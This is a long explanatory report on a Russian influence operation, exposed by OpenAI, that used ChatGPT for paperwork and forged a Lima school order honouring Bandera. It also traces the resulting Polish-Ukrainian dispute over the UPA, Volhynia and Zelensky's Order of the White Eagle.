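# Political fallout of the Russian operation Dark Clark in Poland, Ukraine and the European Parliament

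## The Russian operation and the history it exploited

Dark Clark was a Russian covert influence operation in Latin America that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, exposed on 8 October 2026. By their own account, its operators posed in May 2026 as the education authority of Lima, Peru, and sent schools a forged order to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader of the 1930s and 1940s. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one school held such an event. A Polish weekly carried the story in July, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament (MEP) responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* is the main account of the operation. The journalist Huo Jingnan followed the story from Lima to the MEP in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT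 for influence campaigns* (2026). Many Poles associate Bandera with the mass killing of Polish villagers during the Second World War, and by 2026 Poland and Ukraine were already quarrelling over how to remember the killings.

### How the operators worked

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines a covert influence operation as a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or political outcomes by people who hide who they are or what they intend. Dark Clark's main purpose was to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. A smaller part of the operation seemed meant to influence domestic politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. All the countries OpenAI named as targets were Latin American. Poland was involved in only one episode, although the operators later counted the Polish coverage among their successes.

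OpenAI does not allow access to its models from Russia, so the operators connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. They wrote to ChatGPT mostly in Russian and used it mainly to draft reports on their activities for an unidentified superior, and to translate and edit. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to make campaign material.

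ChatGPT produced some of the fakes, including "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). At least a few of the false claims spread widely enough for fact-checkers to examine them and officials to deny them. One trick, in Ecuador, closely resembled the Peruvian one. According to BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту*, forged instructions led some schools to stage a ceremonial oath of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the former head of the American private military company Blackwater. The regional press made a scandal of it, and the education minister condemned it.

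None of this needed a language model, since forged letters on official letterhead are an old Soviet technique. OpenAI itself wrote that the operation "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI had made some of the work easier. Dark Clark's best-documented success began with an email to schools, and the operators used ChatGPT mostly for paperwork. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), an agency story in The Straits Times, therefore describes the case poorly when it presents it as an illustration of how states can use AI to spread propaganda "on a mass scale".

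The operators' most elaborate creation was the Social Research Center, an institute that presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. They seem to have run it through an invented woman, Mia Clark, after whom the operation is named. According to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026), they used the Clark persona to hire researchers in Latin America, pay their salaries and direct their work. The staff interviewed experts and wrote up the results. OpenAI counted more than 60 articles published through the centre and judged that most of its content was original work by these employees. The available evidence indicates that they did not know they were working for Russians.

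OpenAI called this the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted in two and a half years. The International Burke Institute, a Russian front that OpenAI had exposed in August 2026, was simpler. It described itself as an expert community based in Israel, published copied research and put real scholars' names on articles they had not written. Anyone who searched for the originals or wrote to the supposed authors could have exposed it. Neither check would expose a centre with real, paid employees who do their own interviews. According to NPR, OpenAI itself compared the operation to a Russian one from 2020 that posed as an independent news outlet.

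The centre's purpose is less clear, since research on Indian migrants does Ukraine no harm. The operators presumably wanted the reputation and contacts that a working institute builds up, which they could have used later for something else. Nothing in the public account indicates that the centre had any part in the Lima forgery, but the same ChatGPT accounts were used for both. The centre matters here mainly because it shows how much patience and money the operators had.

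### Who was behind it

Investigators can attribute an operation to a country, an organisation or the government office that gives the orders. OpenAI said fairly firmly that the accounts originated in Russia. The use of Russian and of VPNs fits that finding, though neither proves it alone, since people in many countries write Russian and anyone can buy a VPN. OpenAI holds the records that could settle the point. It says it has shared information with the relevant authorities, but other outsiders have to take the finding on trust.

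OpenAI was much more careful about identifying the organisation behind the campaign. It did not attribute the campaign to any named actor, but said the evidence suggested connections with Politology, also known as La Compañía ("the Company"), which earlier investigations had described as a successor to Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence work. Prigozhin, who died in August 2023, was the businessman behind the Wagner mercenary group and the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg organisation that tried to influence the 2016 American election.

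Lautman describes two pieces of evidence for the suggested connection. The operators claimed credit for activities that investigators had already tied to Politology, including a made-up story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs, and anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. They also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner. OpenAI could not determine whether one organisation was responsible for both sets of activity.

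That caution looks right, because the stronger half of this evidence is the operators' own claim to their boss that they did Politology's work. They might have said so because it was true, or because they had read about the work in the newspapers and needed something to report. There is good evidence, set out below, that Dark Clark's operators padded their record in this way. The questions about Politology are also inconclusive, since either an employee or a rival contractor might want to know what outsiders had found out about the firm.

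Retellings have presented a possible link between Politology and the campaign as a finding, without new evidence. In November, BlackSeaNews reported that, according to the researchers, Politology had conducted the campaign. It took the story from another Ukrainian outlet, which had taken it from a third.

Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, may be behind Politology. In February 2026 Forbidden Stories, a consortium of investigative journalists, and its partners published an investigation based on leaked internal documents. According to Lautman's summary, the SVR had taken over Politology and continued its operations in Africa and Latin America, where more than 60 Russian operatives recruited journalists, paid local media to print stories and cultivated politicians. In July INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology was paying for subscriptions to ChatGPT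 and Claude. It tied the invoices to a coordinator in the Central African Republic, but nobody has shown that the accounts had anything to do with Dark Clark. Attributing the Lima forgery to Russian intelligence therefore requires linking Dark Clark to Politology, which the evidence only suggests, and Politology to the SVR, which the leaked documents support.

### What the internal reports are worth

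Most of what outsiders know about Dark Clark's intentions comes from internal reports that the operators wrote for their superiors with ChatGPT's help. Investigators of influence operations seldom see such documents, and usually have to work back from a suspicious article or a cluster of fake accounts to a sponsor. In these reports, the operators described whom they had impersonated, what they were trying to do and which publications they regarded as results. BlackSeaNews reports that the forgery had already come to light through an inquiry by the Ukrainian embassy and a warning from Peru's education ministry. The internal reports linked the fake to a group of operators in Russia, who also claimed the Polish coverage as their work. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the underlings had wanted a shortcut, as many people do with AI, and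 that "in this case it helped get them caught".

But the operators had reason to exaggerate in their reports to their bosses, and they did. OpenAI found them taking credit for events they had nothing to do with, and warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". According to a third-hand account in BlackSeaNews, they asked ChatGPT to find real incidents that they could pass off as their own. In the same reports, they claimed credit for a false story about a Brazilian influencer sold to Ukraine and rumours of limits on cash withdrawals from Bolivian banks.

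OpenAI looked for press stories matching the operators' account of the Lima episode and found them in Peru and Poland. These stories don't establish that the operators caused the incidents, because someone looking for incidents to claim would pick ones that had made the news. An internal report would be better evidence if it contained details that only a participant could have known when it was written, such as the address that sent the false email or unpublished photographs that a school had returned. The operators did tell their superiors that they had used a fake email address and that some schools had returned photographs of their events. How far to believe them depends a good deal on whether either detail was public at the time.

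The operators' claim to have sent a forged circular is also more plausible than their claims about what followed. Sending one takes little effort, and they were in a position to know whether they had done it. They did not control what an editor in Warsaw or an MEP in Brussels did afterwards, and they had an interest in describing it as their own achievement. Linvill calls the technique narrative laundering, in which a false story passes through a chain of outlets until its origin disappears and it looks like ordinary news. It is quite possible that the operators planted the story at one end of such a chain and that people with purposes of their own did everything else.

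### Bandera, Petliura and the lost war for independence

OpenAI wrote that the fake "both fed on, and fed into, historical tensions" between Ukrainians and Poles. The tensions go back to the end of the First World War, when the empires that had ruled the two peoples collapsed and both peoples tried to found states on some of the same land. Poland won its war with the Ukrainians of eastern Galicia, the region around Lviv, in 1919. Further east, the Ukrainian People's Republic was losing a war against the Bolsheviks.

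Its leader was Symon Petliura (1879–1926), a socialist journalist who had become head of government and of the army. In April 1920 he gave up the Ukrainian claim to eastern Galicia in return for an alliance with Józef Piłsudski, the Polish head of state. Polish and Ukrainian troops took Kyiv together in May and lost it within weeks. The next year Poland made peace with the Soviets and divided the Ukrainian lands with them. Poles who remember Petliura therefore tend to see him as an ally, while many Galician Ukrainians of the time thought he had betrayed them.

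Tens of thousands of Jews died in the pogroms in Ukraine between 1918 and 1921, and soldiers nominally under Petliura's command committed many of those murders. He issued orders against pogroms, but historians still argue over how late they came and how hard he tried to enforce them. Sholem Schwarzbard, a Jewish émigré who held Petliura responsible, shot him dead in Paris in 1926, and a French jury acquitted Schwarzbard. Soviet propagandists later used "Petliurite" and "Banderite" almost interchangeably as insults for Ukrainian nationalists. Petliura and Bandera are therefore often mentioned together, although they belonged to different generations and had opposite policies towards Poland.

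Bandera (1909–1959) grew up in Galicia under Polish rule, among people whom Petliura's defeat had radicalised. Veterans of the lost war and younger radicals founded the Organisation of Ukrainian Nationalists (OUN) in Vienna in 1929. They wanted an independent state on all the land they considered Ukrainian, ruled as a dictatorship by a single movement, and they were willing to use terror to get it. In 1934 an OUN gunman killed Poland's interior minister, Bronisław Pieracki, in Warsaw. Bandera, then 25, was running the OUN's network inside Poland. A Polish court sentenced him to death for his part in the murder, then commuted the sentence to life imprisonment. He got out of prison in September 1939, when Germany and the Soviet Union destroyed the Polish state. Within a year and a half the OUN had split, and Bandera led the younger, more radical faction, usually called the OUN-B.

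That faction sought German support. Two battalions of its followers served under German command in the invasion of the Soviet Union, and on 30 June 1941 Bandera's deputy Yaroslav Stetsko proclaimed a Ukrainian state in Lviv that would work closely with the Reich. In the days that followed, members of an OUN-B militia took part in a pogrom against the city's Jews. Hitler's government did not want a Ukrainian state, so it arrested Bandera and held him until the autumn of 1944, for much of that time in the Sachsenhausen concentration camp.

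Bandera was thus a German prisoner when his followers killed Poles in Volhynia, as his defenders emphasize. Critics reply that the killers belonged to his faction, acted on its programme of a state without national minorities, and called themselves Banderites. No known order for the massacres comes from Bandera, but he did not repudiate them afterwards.

### The killings in Volhynia

Volhynia is a rural region north of Galicia, now in north-western Ukraine. Before the war about two thirds of its people were Ukrainian and about a sixth were Polish. Early in 1943 the OUN-B built up a partisan force there, the Ukrainian Insurgent Army (UPA). Many of its recruits were Ukrainian policemen who took their weapons and deserted German service that spring. Some of them had helped the Germans murder Volhynia's Jews the year before.

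The UPA's local commanders expected the war to end as the First World War had, with both empires exhausted and Poles and Ukrainians fighting over the border. They believed Poland would have no claim to a region without Poles, so their units surrounded Polish villages, often with local peasants carrying axes and pitchforks, killed men, women and children, and burned the houses. On Sunday 11 July 1943 they attacked about a hundred settlements, in some cases while people were at Mass. In 1944 the campaign moved south into eastern Galicia, where the UPA more often ordered Poles to leave before attacking.

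Poles formed self-defence units. Some joined the German police or the Soviet partisans, and some took revenge. Units of the Polish underground killed Ukrainian civilians at Sahryń in March 1944 and at Pawłokoma a year later, and many more in smaller attacks.

Nobody has an exact count of the dead, because whole villages disappeared along with anyone who might have listed the victims. Władysław Siemaszko and his daughter Ewa, who spent years collecting testimony, documented more than 30,000 Polish deaths in Volhynia, and Ewa later estimated the total there at about 60,000. The Polish historian Grzegorz Motyka gives a range of 40,000 to 60,000. The political scientist Ivan Katchanovski starts his range at 35,000 and thinks the lower end more likely. The much larger numbers in political speeches generally cover a larger area, so they may be consistent with these estimates. Motyka estimates about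 100,000 deaths, and Ewa Siemaszko about 130,000, when eastern Galicia and the neighbouring districts are included.

Motyka estimates that Poles killed 2,000 to 3,000 Ukrainians in Volhynia and 10,000 to 20,000 across the whole conflict up to 1947. Some other estimates reach 30,000.

The name for the killings is disputed as bitterly as the number of dead. Poland's parliament declared them a genocide in 2016. Some Ukrainian historians, the best known being Volodymyr Viatrovych, describe a Polish-Ukrainian war in which both sides committed crimes. Both sides did commit crimes, but even the estimates most favourable to the UPA give several Polish dead for each Ukrainian, and the attacks of July 1943 were too numerous and too well timed to have been local feuds. Motyka, who has also written at length about Polish crimes against Ukrainians, considers the UPA's campaign an ethnic cleansing that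 meets the definition of genocide.

### Why one name has two meanings

After the Germans left, the UPA fought Soviet rule into the early 1950s. Soviet forces responded by killing more than 150,000 people in western Ukraine, according to their own records, and deporting some 200,000. A Soviet agent murdered Bandera in Munich in 1959. For the next three decades, Soviet officials called almost any Ukrainian who wanted independence a Banderite. As Lautman notes, Moscow still uses the name to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state.

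The Kremlin used Bandera's name for everyone who resisted it, so taking up the name became a way for Ukrainians to resist, roughly the reverse of what Moscow intended. Many Ukrainians who honour the UPA think of the partisans who held out in the forests against Stalin, and know little about Volhynia, which Soviet schools did not teach. President Viktor Yushchenko made Bandera a Hero of Ukraine in January 2010. The European Parliament deplored the award a month later, and a Ukrainian court soon annulled it. In 2015 a Ukrainian law recognised members of the OUN and the UPA as fighters for independence. The Ukrainian polling firm Rating found that about a fifth of Ukrainians had a positive opinion of Bandera in 2012. In April 2022, when Ukraine had been fighting off Russia's full-scale invasion for two months, about three quarters did.

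Poles came to remember these events differently. The survivors fled or were resettled, many of them to the formerly German lands that Poland received in 1945, and the communist government discouraged talk of the lost eastern territories, which now belonged to its Soviet ally. Families kept the story among themselves until after 1989, when it reached the public while witnesses were still alive to tell it. Their story was much more about neighbours who killed with axes than about anyone's struggle against Stalin. Poles who hear Bandera praised are therefore likely to think first of those villages.

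The name would mean very little to anyone in a Lima classroom, but people in Poland were bound to react quite differently to a report that Ukrainians were having foreign children honour it.

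## The forged school order in Lima and how it was exposed

On 17 July 2026 the director of Lima's education authority disowned a circular that carried his name. The authority (DRELM, from its Spanish initials) belongs to Peru's education ministry and supervises the capital's schools through seven local offices, each called a UGEL. On 20 July one of these offices, UGEL 06, passed the warning on to the public and private schools in its area. Its letter, *Oficio Múltiple N.º 00018-2026-MINEDU/VMGI-DRELM-UGEL06/DIR* (2026), has both the director's memorandum and the forged order attached, so anyone can check, without relying on OpenAI or the operators, what the forgers asked for and why the authority rejected it.

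### What the order demanded

The forged order, dated 12 May 2026, is addressed to the heads of every public and private school in metropolitan Lima. It tells them to hold an activity of 10 to 15 minutes during school hours on 21 May to mark the National Day of Cultural and Linguistic Diversity, although the clause that makes the activity compulsory mentions only public schools. 21 May is the United Nations' World Day for Cultural Diversity for Dialogue and Development, so a head who checked a calendar would have found no reason for suspicion. The annex to the order also uses the end of the UN title. BlackSeaNews calls the national day an invention, while the Peruvian authority objected to the activity but not to the day.

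The forged order required teachers to print portraits of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, and of Petliura and Bandera. Teachers were to show these to their pupils and explain what the three men had contributed to Ukrainian culture and why modern Ukraine regards them as heroes. The grouping makes more sense as an attack on Zelensky than as part of a day about culture, since it associates a sitting president with two men whose names recall pogroms and massacres. Zelensky was a comedian before he went into politics and Petliura was a journalist, but nobody honours Bandera for work in the arts. The forgers added bland language about tolerance and solidarity between peoples, and claimed "institutional coordination" with the Ukrainian embassy.

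Much of the order concerns proof that the activity took place. Every school had to supply at least seven photographs, a video and a PDF report on its own letterhead. The report had to give the approximate number of pupils, their grades, the date and time, and the name and post of the staff member responsible. Schools had to send everything to a Gmail address by 9 p.m. the same day. The three best schools would each receive a grant of US$15,000, but only schools that sent complete reports could compete. The forgers also encouraged schools to publicise the activity on their official social media accounts.

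A forged letter is a weak basis for a news story because the first official who sees it can disown it. Photographs of Peruvian children looking at a portrait of Bandera would have been much better because they would have been genuine, and the school would have confirmed the event to any reporter who called. If the school had also posted about it, a newspaper could have found the story without any contact with the operators. Nobody would have needed to mention the order, and readers would have seen a real school, real portraits and a Ukrainian embassy that had apparently arranged everything.

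The demands were also easy to meet, since a school could easily spare a quarter of an hour. Many heads would rather follow a dull instruction from above than question it. Heads had at most nine days between the date on the letter and the event. Under the order, the seven UGELs were to help schools comply, but schools were to send their reports directly to the false address, where no local official would see them.

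The forgers knew roughly what such a letter looks like. They cited Peru's General Education Law and the national curriculum, and put rows of officials' initials at the foot, as the authority does. But they made two small slips. The genuine letter and memorandum have five-digit serial numbers, 00018 and 00169, while the forgery has just 12. The forgery also calls the prize "un grant", an English word that Russian has borrowed too, where a Peruvian official would more probably have written *subvención*. The authority mentioned neither slip, and a busy head teacher would probably not have paused over them.

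### How the authority exposed it

The memorandum begins with the file number printed on the order. When officials looked it up in the authority's electronic document system, they found a private citizen's request to register for an electronic mailbox, which had no connection with the supposed activity. This is the best of the checks because it relies on the authority's own records, which forging a document does not change. Since the number did exist, the forgers may have copied it from a genuine document. They may also have made up a number in the right format, which would quite likely have matched an existing file in a long series.

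The Ukrainian embassy told the authority that it had nothing to do with the activity and had sent no documents about it. This denial alone would be weak evidence, because the embassy would have had reason to deny promoting Bandera to schoolchildren even if it had done so. But a real joint programme would have needed a Peruvian partner, and the director who had supposedly agreed to it had just declared the order false.

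Any school could have detected the forgery on the day by checking the reply address. The forgers had put the authority's real web domain before the @ sign, where anyone opening a Gmail account can write almost anything. The part after the sign showed that the account was not official. The authority also objected to the demand for photographs and video, and to the promised money, which had no administrative basis. According to the order, the rules of the competition would follow in a later document.

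The authority refers to the document's "falsity" in the memorandum's subject line, and writes in the text that it shows "signs of forgery" and is "false or not institutionally recognised". Read strictly, the last phrase would also cover an unauthorised letter by someone inside the authority. The borrowed file number and the Gmail account make that unlikely, and the man named at the bottom of the order signed the memorandum against it.

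The memorandum supports the report that the embassy's inquiry exposed the fraud, since it lists a communication from the embassy and the order itself as the authority's sources of information. By then, eight weeks had passed since 21 May.

The authority told schools not to carry out or circulate the order, and not to hold activities, take pictures, record videos or send reports in response to it. It told them to check official communications only through the state's own channels. Anyone with evidence of where the order had come from or who had spread it was to give it to their UGEL, which would consider administrative, legal or technical action. Most of these instructions came too late to prevent anything, although they could still have stopped a school from answering a second message. Any school that had complied in full had sent pictures of its pupils to strangers, and the director also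 asked the local offices to remind schools about protecting personal data.

### From a forgery to a Russian forgery

The Peruvian papers do not identify a culprit or mention Russia. They prove that somebody forged an order in the authority's name and that it was circulating by mid-July at the latest. The order's contents allow some guesses about the forger. An ordinary swindler would have asked for a fee or a password, but the order contains no such request. A sincere admirer of Bandera would have had little reason to involve the embassy in a forgery. The forger was therefore most likely someone who wanted to embarrass Ukraine, but that description fits many people.

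The case for Russian authorship comes from OpenAI's reading of the operators' internal reports. The forged order fits the operators' account of the episode well, matching the month, the authority, the false email address and the demand for photographs.

The weight of this agreement as evidence depends on when the operators described the email to ChatGPT. If they did so before 17 July, they were describing something that, as far as anyone has shown, only the forgers and the recipients knew about. The Peruvian newspaper account discussed below mentions no order, email or education authority, so it alone would have given a reader no reason to suspect a forgery. If they did so after 20 July, they could have taken every detail from UGEL 06, including the reply address. At least part of their reporting probably dates from July or later, because they counted the Polish coverage among their results.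 Bot Mutiny dates the false email to May, but neither it nor NPR says when the operators described it to ChatGPT, which OpenAI's logs would show.

Even without the date, Russian authorship is the best explanation. The order served the operators' main purpose, and they also claimed the very similar school forgery in Ecuador. Otherwise, a second group with the same aim and method must have forged the order, and the operators must then have found and claimed it. That is possible given their record, but it requires more coincidence.

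### The event at Romeo Luna Victoria

The most detailed account of a school event, La Razón's *Embajada de Ucrania lleva actividad cultural y educativa a colegio* (2026), appeared on 26 June and places it at Romeo Luna Victoria, a school in the Lima district of San Borja. El Comercio's *San Borja* (2026), an unrelated story about a fight between two pupils, describes the school as public, so the compulsory part of the forged order would have applied to it. The surviving letter from UGEL 06 went to other schools, because San Borja comes under UGEL 07, but the director had sent his memorandum to all seven offices, including UGEL 07.

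The event in the newspaper closely resembles the one in the order. The school displayed portraits of Bandera, Petliura and Zelensky, and teachers explained to the pupils what each had contributed to Ukrainian history. A post on X quoted by La Razón describes the same steps as the forgery: staff printed the portraits, the men were presented as heroes, and teachers explained their contribution. It seems very unlikely that whoever wrote the post combined these details by chance. They either knew of an event that had followed the order or had the order in front of them. Only the first explanation means that children actually sat through the lesson.

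The newspaper gave readers little help in deciding between them. It did not date the event or quote anyone from the school or the embassy. Its named sources were two posts on X, the second by someone it described as a Ukrainian citizen, who had heard about the event from a friend on the staff. It also referred to posts by "the organisers" without identifying them. The file name of the article's picture suggests that somebody sent it by WhatsApp on 25 June, five weeks after the activity was supposed to take place. If the operators wrote the posts themselves, the article provides very little independent evidence.

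With the report in Extra, which NPR cites, two Peruvian outlets have reported the event, though they may have drawn on the same posts. The embassy's denial doesn't settle whether it happened, because it covers only the embassy's own role and not what the school did. An event probably did happen. The order was easy to obey, and inventing a story about a named school is risky because someone could still ask the staff. If the school complied in full, there should be a PDF on its letterhead with the name of the person in charge.

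The order and the article differ in two ways that mattered later. In the order, the education authority requires the activity and the embassy only cooperates, while the article describes the embassy as the sponsor and gives no sign that the teachers were compelled. The staff presumably held the activity because they believed they had to, but the article presented it as Ukrainian cultural diplomacy.

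The article also says, based on the organisers' posts, that the embassy had supplied teaching materials disputing the Ukrainian insurgents' responsibility for the Volhynia massacres. The forged order does not mention Volhynia. Few people in Lima would have known the name, but Polish readers would have found the denial far more offensive than the portraits. Whoever added this detail may have had readers outside Peru in mind, or may have just repeated a standard accusation against admirers of Bandera. The embassy told the authority that it had sent no documents connected with the event.

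The evidence that other schools complied is much weaker. It consists of the operators' own statement, relayed by Lautman, that more than one had done so. No Peruvian document or news report cited in the accounts of the case confirms a second school. The authority's memorandum gives no number of recipients and names no school that complied, and its request for information suggests that officials did not yet know how widely the order had spread. The lack of official confirmation is weak evidence either way, because a head who had been tricked would have had little reason to report it.

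### Whether ChatGPT helped to write it

Nobody has shown that OpenAI's model wrote the school order. Antoniuk reports that the model produced some of the operators' fakes, but does not name the order as one of them. The operators used the model mainly for paperwork, which makes it somewhat less likely that they used it for this fake. It would have been a convenient way to turn a Russian draft into official Spanish, but they could also have adapted a genuine circular or found a Spanish speaker. Either a person or a model could have carried the stray "grant" over from a Russian draft, so the word does not settle whether a model was used. OpenAI could observe only what the operators did with its own models, and they may have written the order with another company's model or with none.

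## What Poland and Ukraine were already disputing in 2026

By 26 June 2026, when La Razón reported the event at Romeo Luna Victoria, Poland's president had stripped Zelensky of the country's highest honour. Zelensky had sent the medal back and called off a visit to Gdańsk, and other senior Ukrainians had returned their own Polish decorations. The two countries' dispute was over the name of an army unit and was unrelated to Peru. It was already a month old, and the fake at most added to it.

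### The thaw of late 2025

Relations were already strained in 2025. That year Poles elected as president Karol Nawrocki, a historian backed by the main opposition party, Law and Justice (PiS). Edwin Bendyk, who heads the Batory Foundation, a Warsaw organisation that works with civic groups in both countries, recalls in *Polska i Ukraina* "excesses" during the campaign and then awkward manoeuvring over which president should visit the other first. In the end Zelensky travelled to Warsaw on 19 December. The Ukrainians thought the talks went well, even though Nawrocki stressed that he wanted more gratitude for Polish help.

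Progress on exhuming the Volhynia victims mattered a great deal in Poland. Kyiv had banned the exhumations but began to grant permits, including one in February 2026. When Nawrocki attacked Zelensky's decision in June, he still listed seven places where Ukraine had agreed to searches and exhumations, and counted them among problems that had gone unsolved for decades. In April the two prime ministers, Donald Tusk and Yuliia Svyrydenko, opened a security conference in Rzeszów. In May historians from both countries held a congress, which produced no breakthrough but showed that they could still talk.

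The thaw between the two governments was only partial. In February the head of Ukraine's state institute for historical memory said that Ukrainians regard the massacres as a "local episode", and his Polish counterparts objected. *Polish-Ukrainian Relations*, by the Warsaw polling institute CBOS, shows that Polish sympathy for Ukrainians was also falling. In 2022, 94% of Poles were willing to accept Ukrainian refugees. By December 2025 only 48% were, and 46% were opposed, which was then the worst result since CBOS began asking the question after Russia annexed Crimea. In March 2026 Poland began phasing out the special law on aid to Ukrainians.

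### A name for a special forces unit

Zelensky signed a decree on 26 May giving the Separate Special Operations Centre "North" the honorary title "named after the Heroes of the UPA", according to Radio Svoboda's *Міністр оборони Польщі закликав українців вшановувати героїв, які об’єднують*. He conferred the title in person the next day, at a ceremony for the tenth anniversary of Ukraine's Special Operations Forces. His office's account, *The President Congratulated Special Operations Forces Warriors* (2026), is mostly about medals, battles and strikes on Russian oil facilities. The new name takes up half a sentence near the end, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone expected trouble with Poland.

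Bendyk thinks that Zelensky most probably considered only the audience at home. In his view, Zelensky knows little about Poland and has nobody in his closest circle who knows it well. The foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, knows Poland well but has little influence on such decisions. Bendyk also thinks it possible that Zelensky foresaw the Polish reaction and decided that the banners under which Ukrainians fight were nobody else's business.

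The choice would have been strange for a Ukrainian president not long before. Zelensky grew up in a Russian-speaking family in Kryvyi Rih, where people long regarded the nationalist underground as alien. In 2013, according to polls that Bendyk cites, 22% of Ukrainians had a positive view of the OUN and UPA and 42% had a negative one. In the east, only 9% were positive. By 2015, after Russia had seized Crimea, 41% were positive and 38% negative. By October 2023, 70% agreed that the UPA had founded a tradition of resisting the aggressor, and a name that would once have divided the army had become fairly safe to use inside Ukraine.

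### The reaction in Warsaw

On 28 May Marcin Bosacki, a Polish deputy foreign minister, complained to the Ukrainian ambassador. The next day the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in its *MFA Statement* (2026) that it was "indignant" and warned that Russian propagandists could use such decisions to weaken relations between the two countries.

Nawrocki also responded on 29 May, saying he would seek to take back the Order of the White Eagle, which his predecessor, Andrzej Duda, had given Zelensky in 2023. According to Notes from Poland's *Ukraine seeks dialogue with Poland over naming of military unit* (2026), he said that by glorifying "bandits, murderers from the UPA" Ukraine had shown it was not ready to join the European family. Nasha Niva's *Polish President Proposed Stripping Zelenskyy of Order* (2026) reports that he added that the decision gave Russian propaganda many pretexts.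 The president and the foreign ministry, who agree on little, had both told Poles within two days that Moscow would exploit the affair.

Press Club Polska (2026), which monitors online discussion, counted 2 million interactions in one day that week and described the reaction to Nawrocki's announcement as the biggest it had ever measured. The anger extended beyond the right. Lech Wałęsa, the former Solidarity leader and president, publicly took off a Ukrainian flag, and Leszek Miller, a former prime minister from the left, condemned Kyiv as sharply as the right did.

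Polish politicians disagreed mainly about how to respond. Tusk, whose liberal government often clashes with Nawrocki, criticised the name but warned that only Russia would gain from a conflict. The leaders of two of his coalition partners, the Left and Poland 2050, opposed withdrawing the order. A senior figure in a third, the Polish People's Party, supported it, saying, "There was an action, now there is a reaction." The defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, appealed to Ukrainians to honour heroes who unite the two nations. European Pravda's *Експрем’єр Польщі про рішення щодо “Героїв УПА* (2026) reported a complaint from the opposition by the former PiS prime minister Mateusz Morawiecki that the Ukrainians had poked Poles in the eye.

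Kyiv tried to calm the dispute while keeping the name. Sybiha called for dialogue on 3 June. Two days later Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Zelensky's office, met Bosacki, Kosiniak-Kamysz and two of Nawrocki's senior officials in Warsaw, according to the chronicle printed with Loew (2026), *Józef Piłsudski. Geschichtspolitik und Erinnerungskultur 100 Jahre nach dem Mai-Umsturz*. The council that oversees the order discussed Nawrocki's proposal on 8 June.

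### Why Nawrocki took back the order

Nawrocki announced his decision to strip Zelensky of the Order of the White Eagle in a video address on 19 June. His main reason, quoted in European Pravda's *Polish president decides to strip Zelenskyy of Order of the White Eagle* (2026), was that the order requires "not only merit, but also respect for the values" on which the Polish community rests. In his view, Zelensky had failed to show that respect by consenting to the name.

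In the full text, which accompanies Cześnik's essay *Karol Nawrockis Präsidentschaft* (2026), Nawrocki also told Poles that the UPA had murdered at least 100,000 Polish citizens because they were Poles, Jews or members of other minorities. Historians' estimates for the whole area reach that figure, but he treated it as a minimum. He said that Poland had asked Ukraine to reconsider and that Ukraine had not. He also found it unacceptable that some of the thousands of Ukrainian soldiers trained by the Polish army would now serve under the UPA's banner.

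He said just as firmly that he was not acting against the Ukrainian nation or changing Poland's security policy. He called Russia the aggressor and said nothing served the Kremlin better than a conflict between Poles and Ukrainians. But he warned that those who did not reject totalitarianism and the cult of violence had no place in the European Union, and he wanted legal penalties for displaying Bandera's red and black flags in Poland.

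Cześnik, a political scientist at SWPS University in Warsaw, sees this as typical of Nawrocki's presidency, which keeps existing alliances but gives historical memory much more weight. He also describes an electoral reason. Nawrocki's supporters include PiS voters who want a generous welfare state and voters of the far-right Confederation who want a small one, but the two groups mostly agree about history and national dignity. An IBRiS poll of 24–27 June, printed in the same issue, found that 91% of PiS voters and 86% of Confederation voters approved of his work. DW's *Poland, Ukraine* (2026) linked the dispute to the next parliamentary election, due in 2027. All this gave Nawrocki and his rivals on the right good reason to keep the subject alive, though it doesn't mean that he was insincere, since he made his career as a historian.

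Zelensky returned the medal the next day, and other senior Ukrainians gave up their Polish honours too, as Sasipornkarn (2026) reported in *Zelenskyy returns Poland's highest honor as row deepens*. On 21 June Tusk called the escalation a strategic mistake that helped only Putin. Polish rules require the prime minister to countersign a withdrawal, and in early June it was unclear whether Tusk would do so. The medal reached Warsaw on 22 June in any case. Euromaidan Press' *Poland stripped Zelenskyy’s White Eagle over a UPA decree—but kept Mussolini’s* (2026) takes its title from a Ukrainian retort.

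Zelensky then stayed away from the international conference on rebuilding Ukraine that Poland hosted in Gdańsk on 25 and 26 June. Svyrydenko went, and she and Tusk jointly declared that disputes about history should not call the two nations' common future into question. On 28 June Zelensky told Ukrainians that nobody would ever dictate to them whom to thank or which heroes to respect. The two foreign ministers met in Warsaw on 3 July and called for de-escalation and for historians and churches to take over the argument.

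### July

On 7 July the college of Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, the state body that investigates Nazi and communist crimes and that Nawrocki used to run, unanimously adopted a statement. *Oświadczenie Kolegium Instytutu Pamięci Narodowej* (2026) called the unit's name an insult to the victims and to the whole Polish nation. It also accused members of Ukraine's political, academic and cultural elites of endorsing the "Banderite movement" and denying that it had committed genocide.

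The college also objected that leaders of the OUN and UPA were to be buried in the National Pantheon that Ukraine planned to build. The decree had honoured the UPA's fighters in general. The pantheon extended the dispute to individual leaders, and any report of Ukrainians honouring Bandera would now fit an existing Polish grievance.

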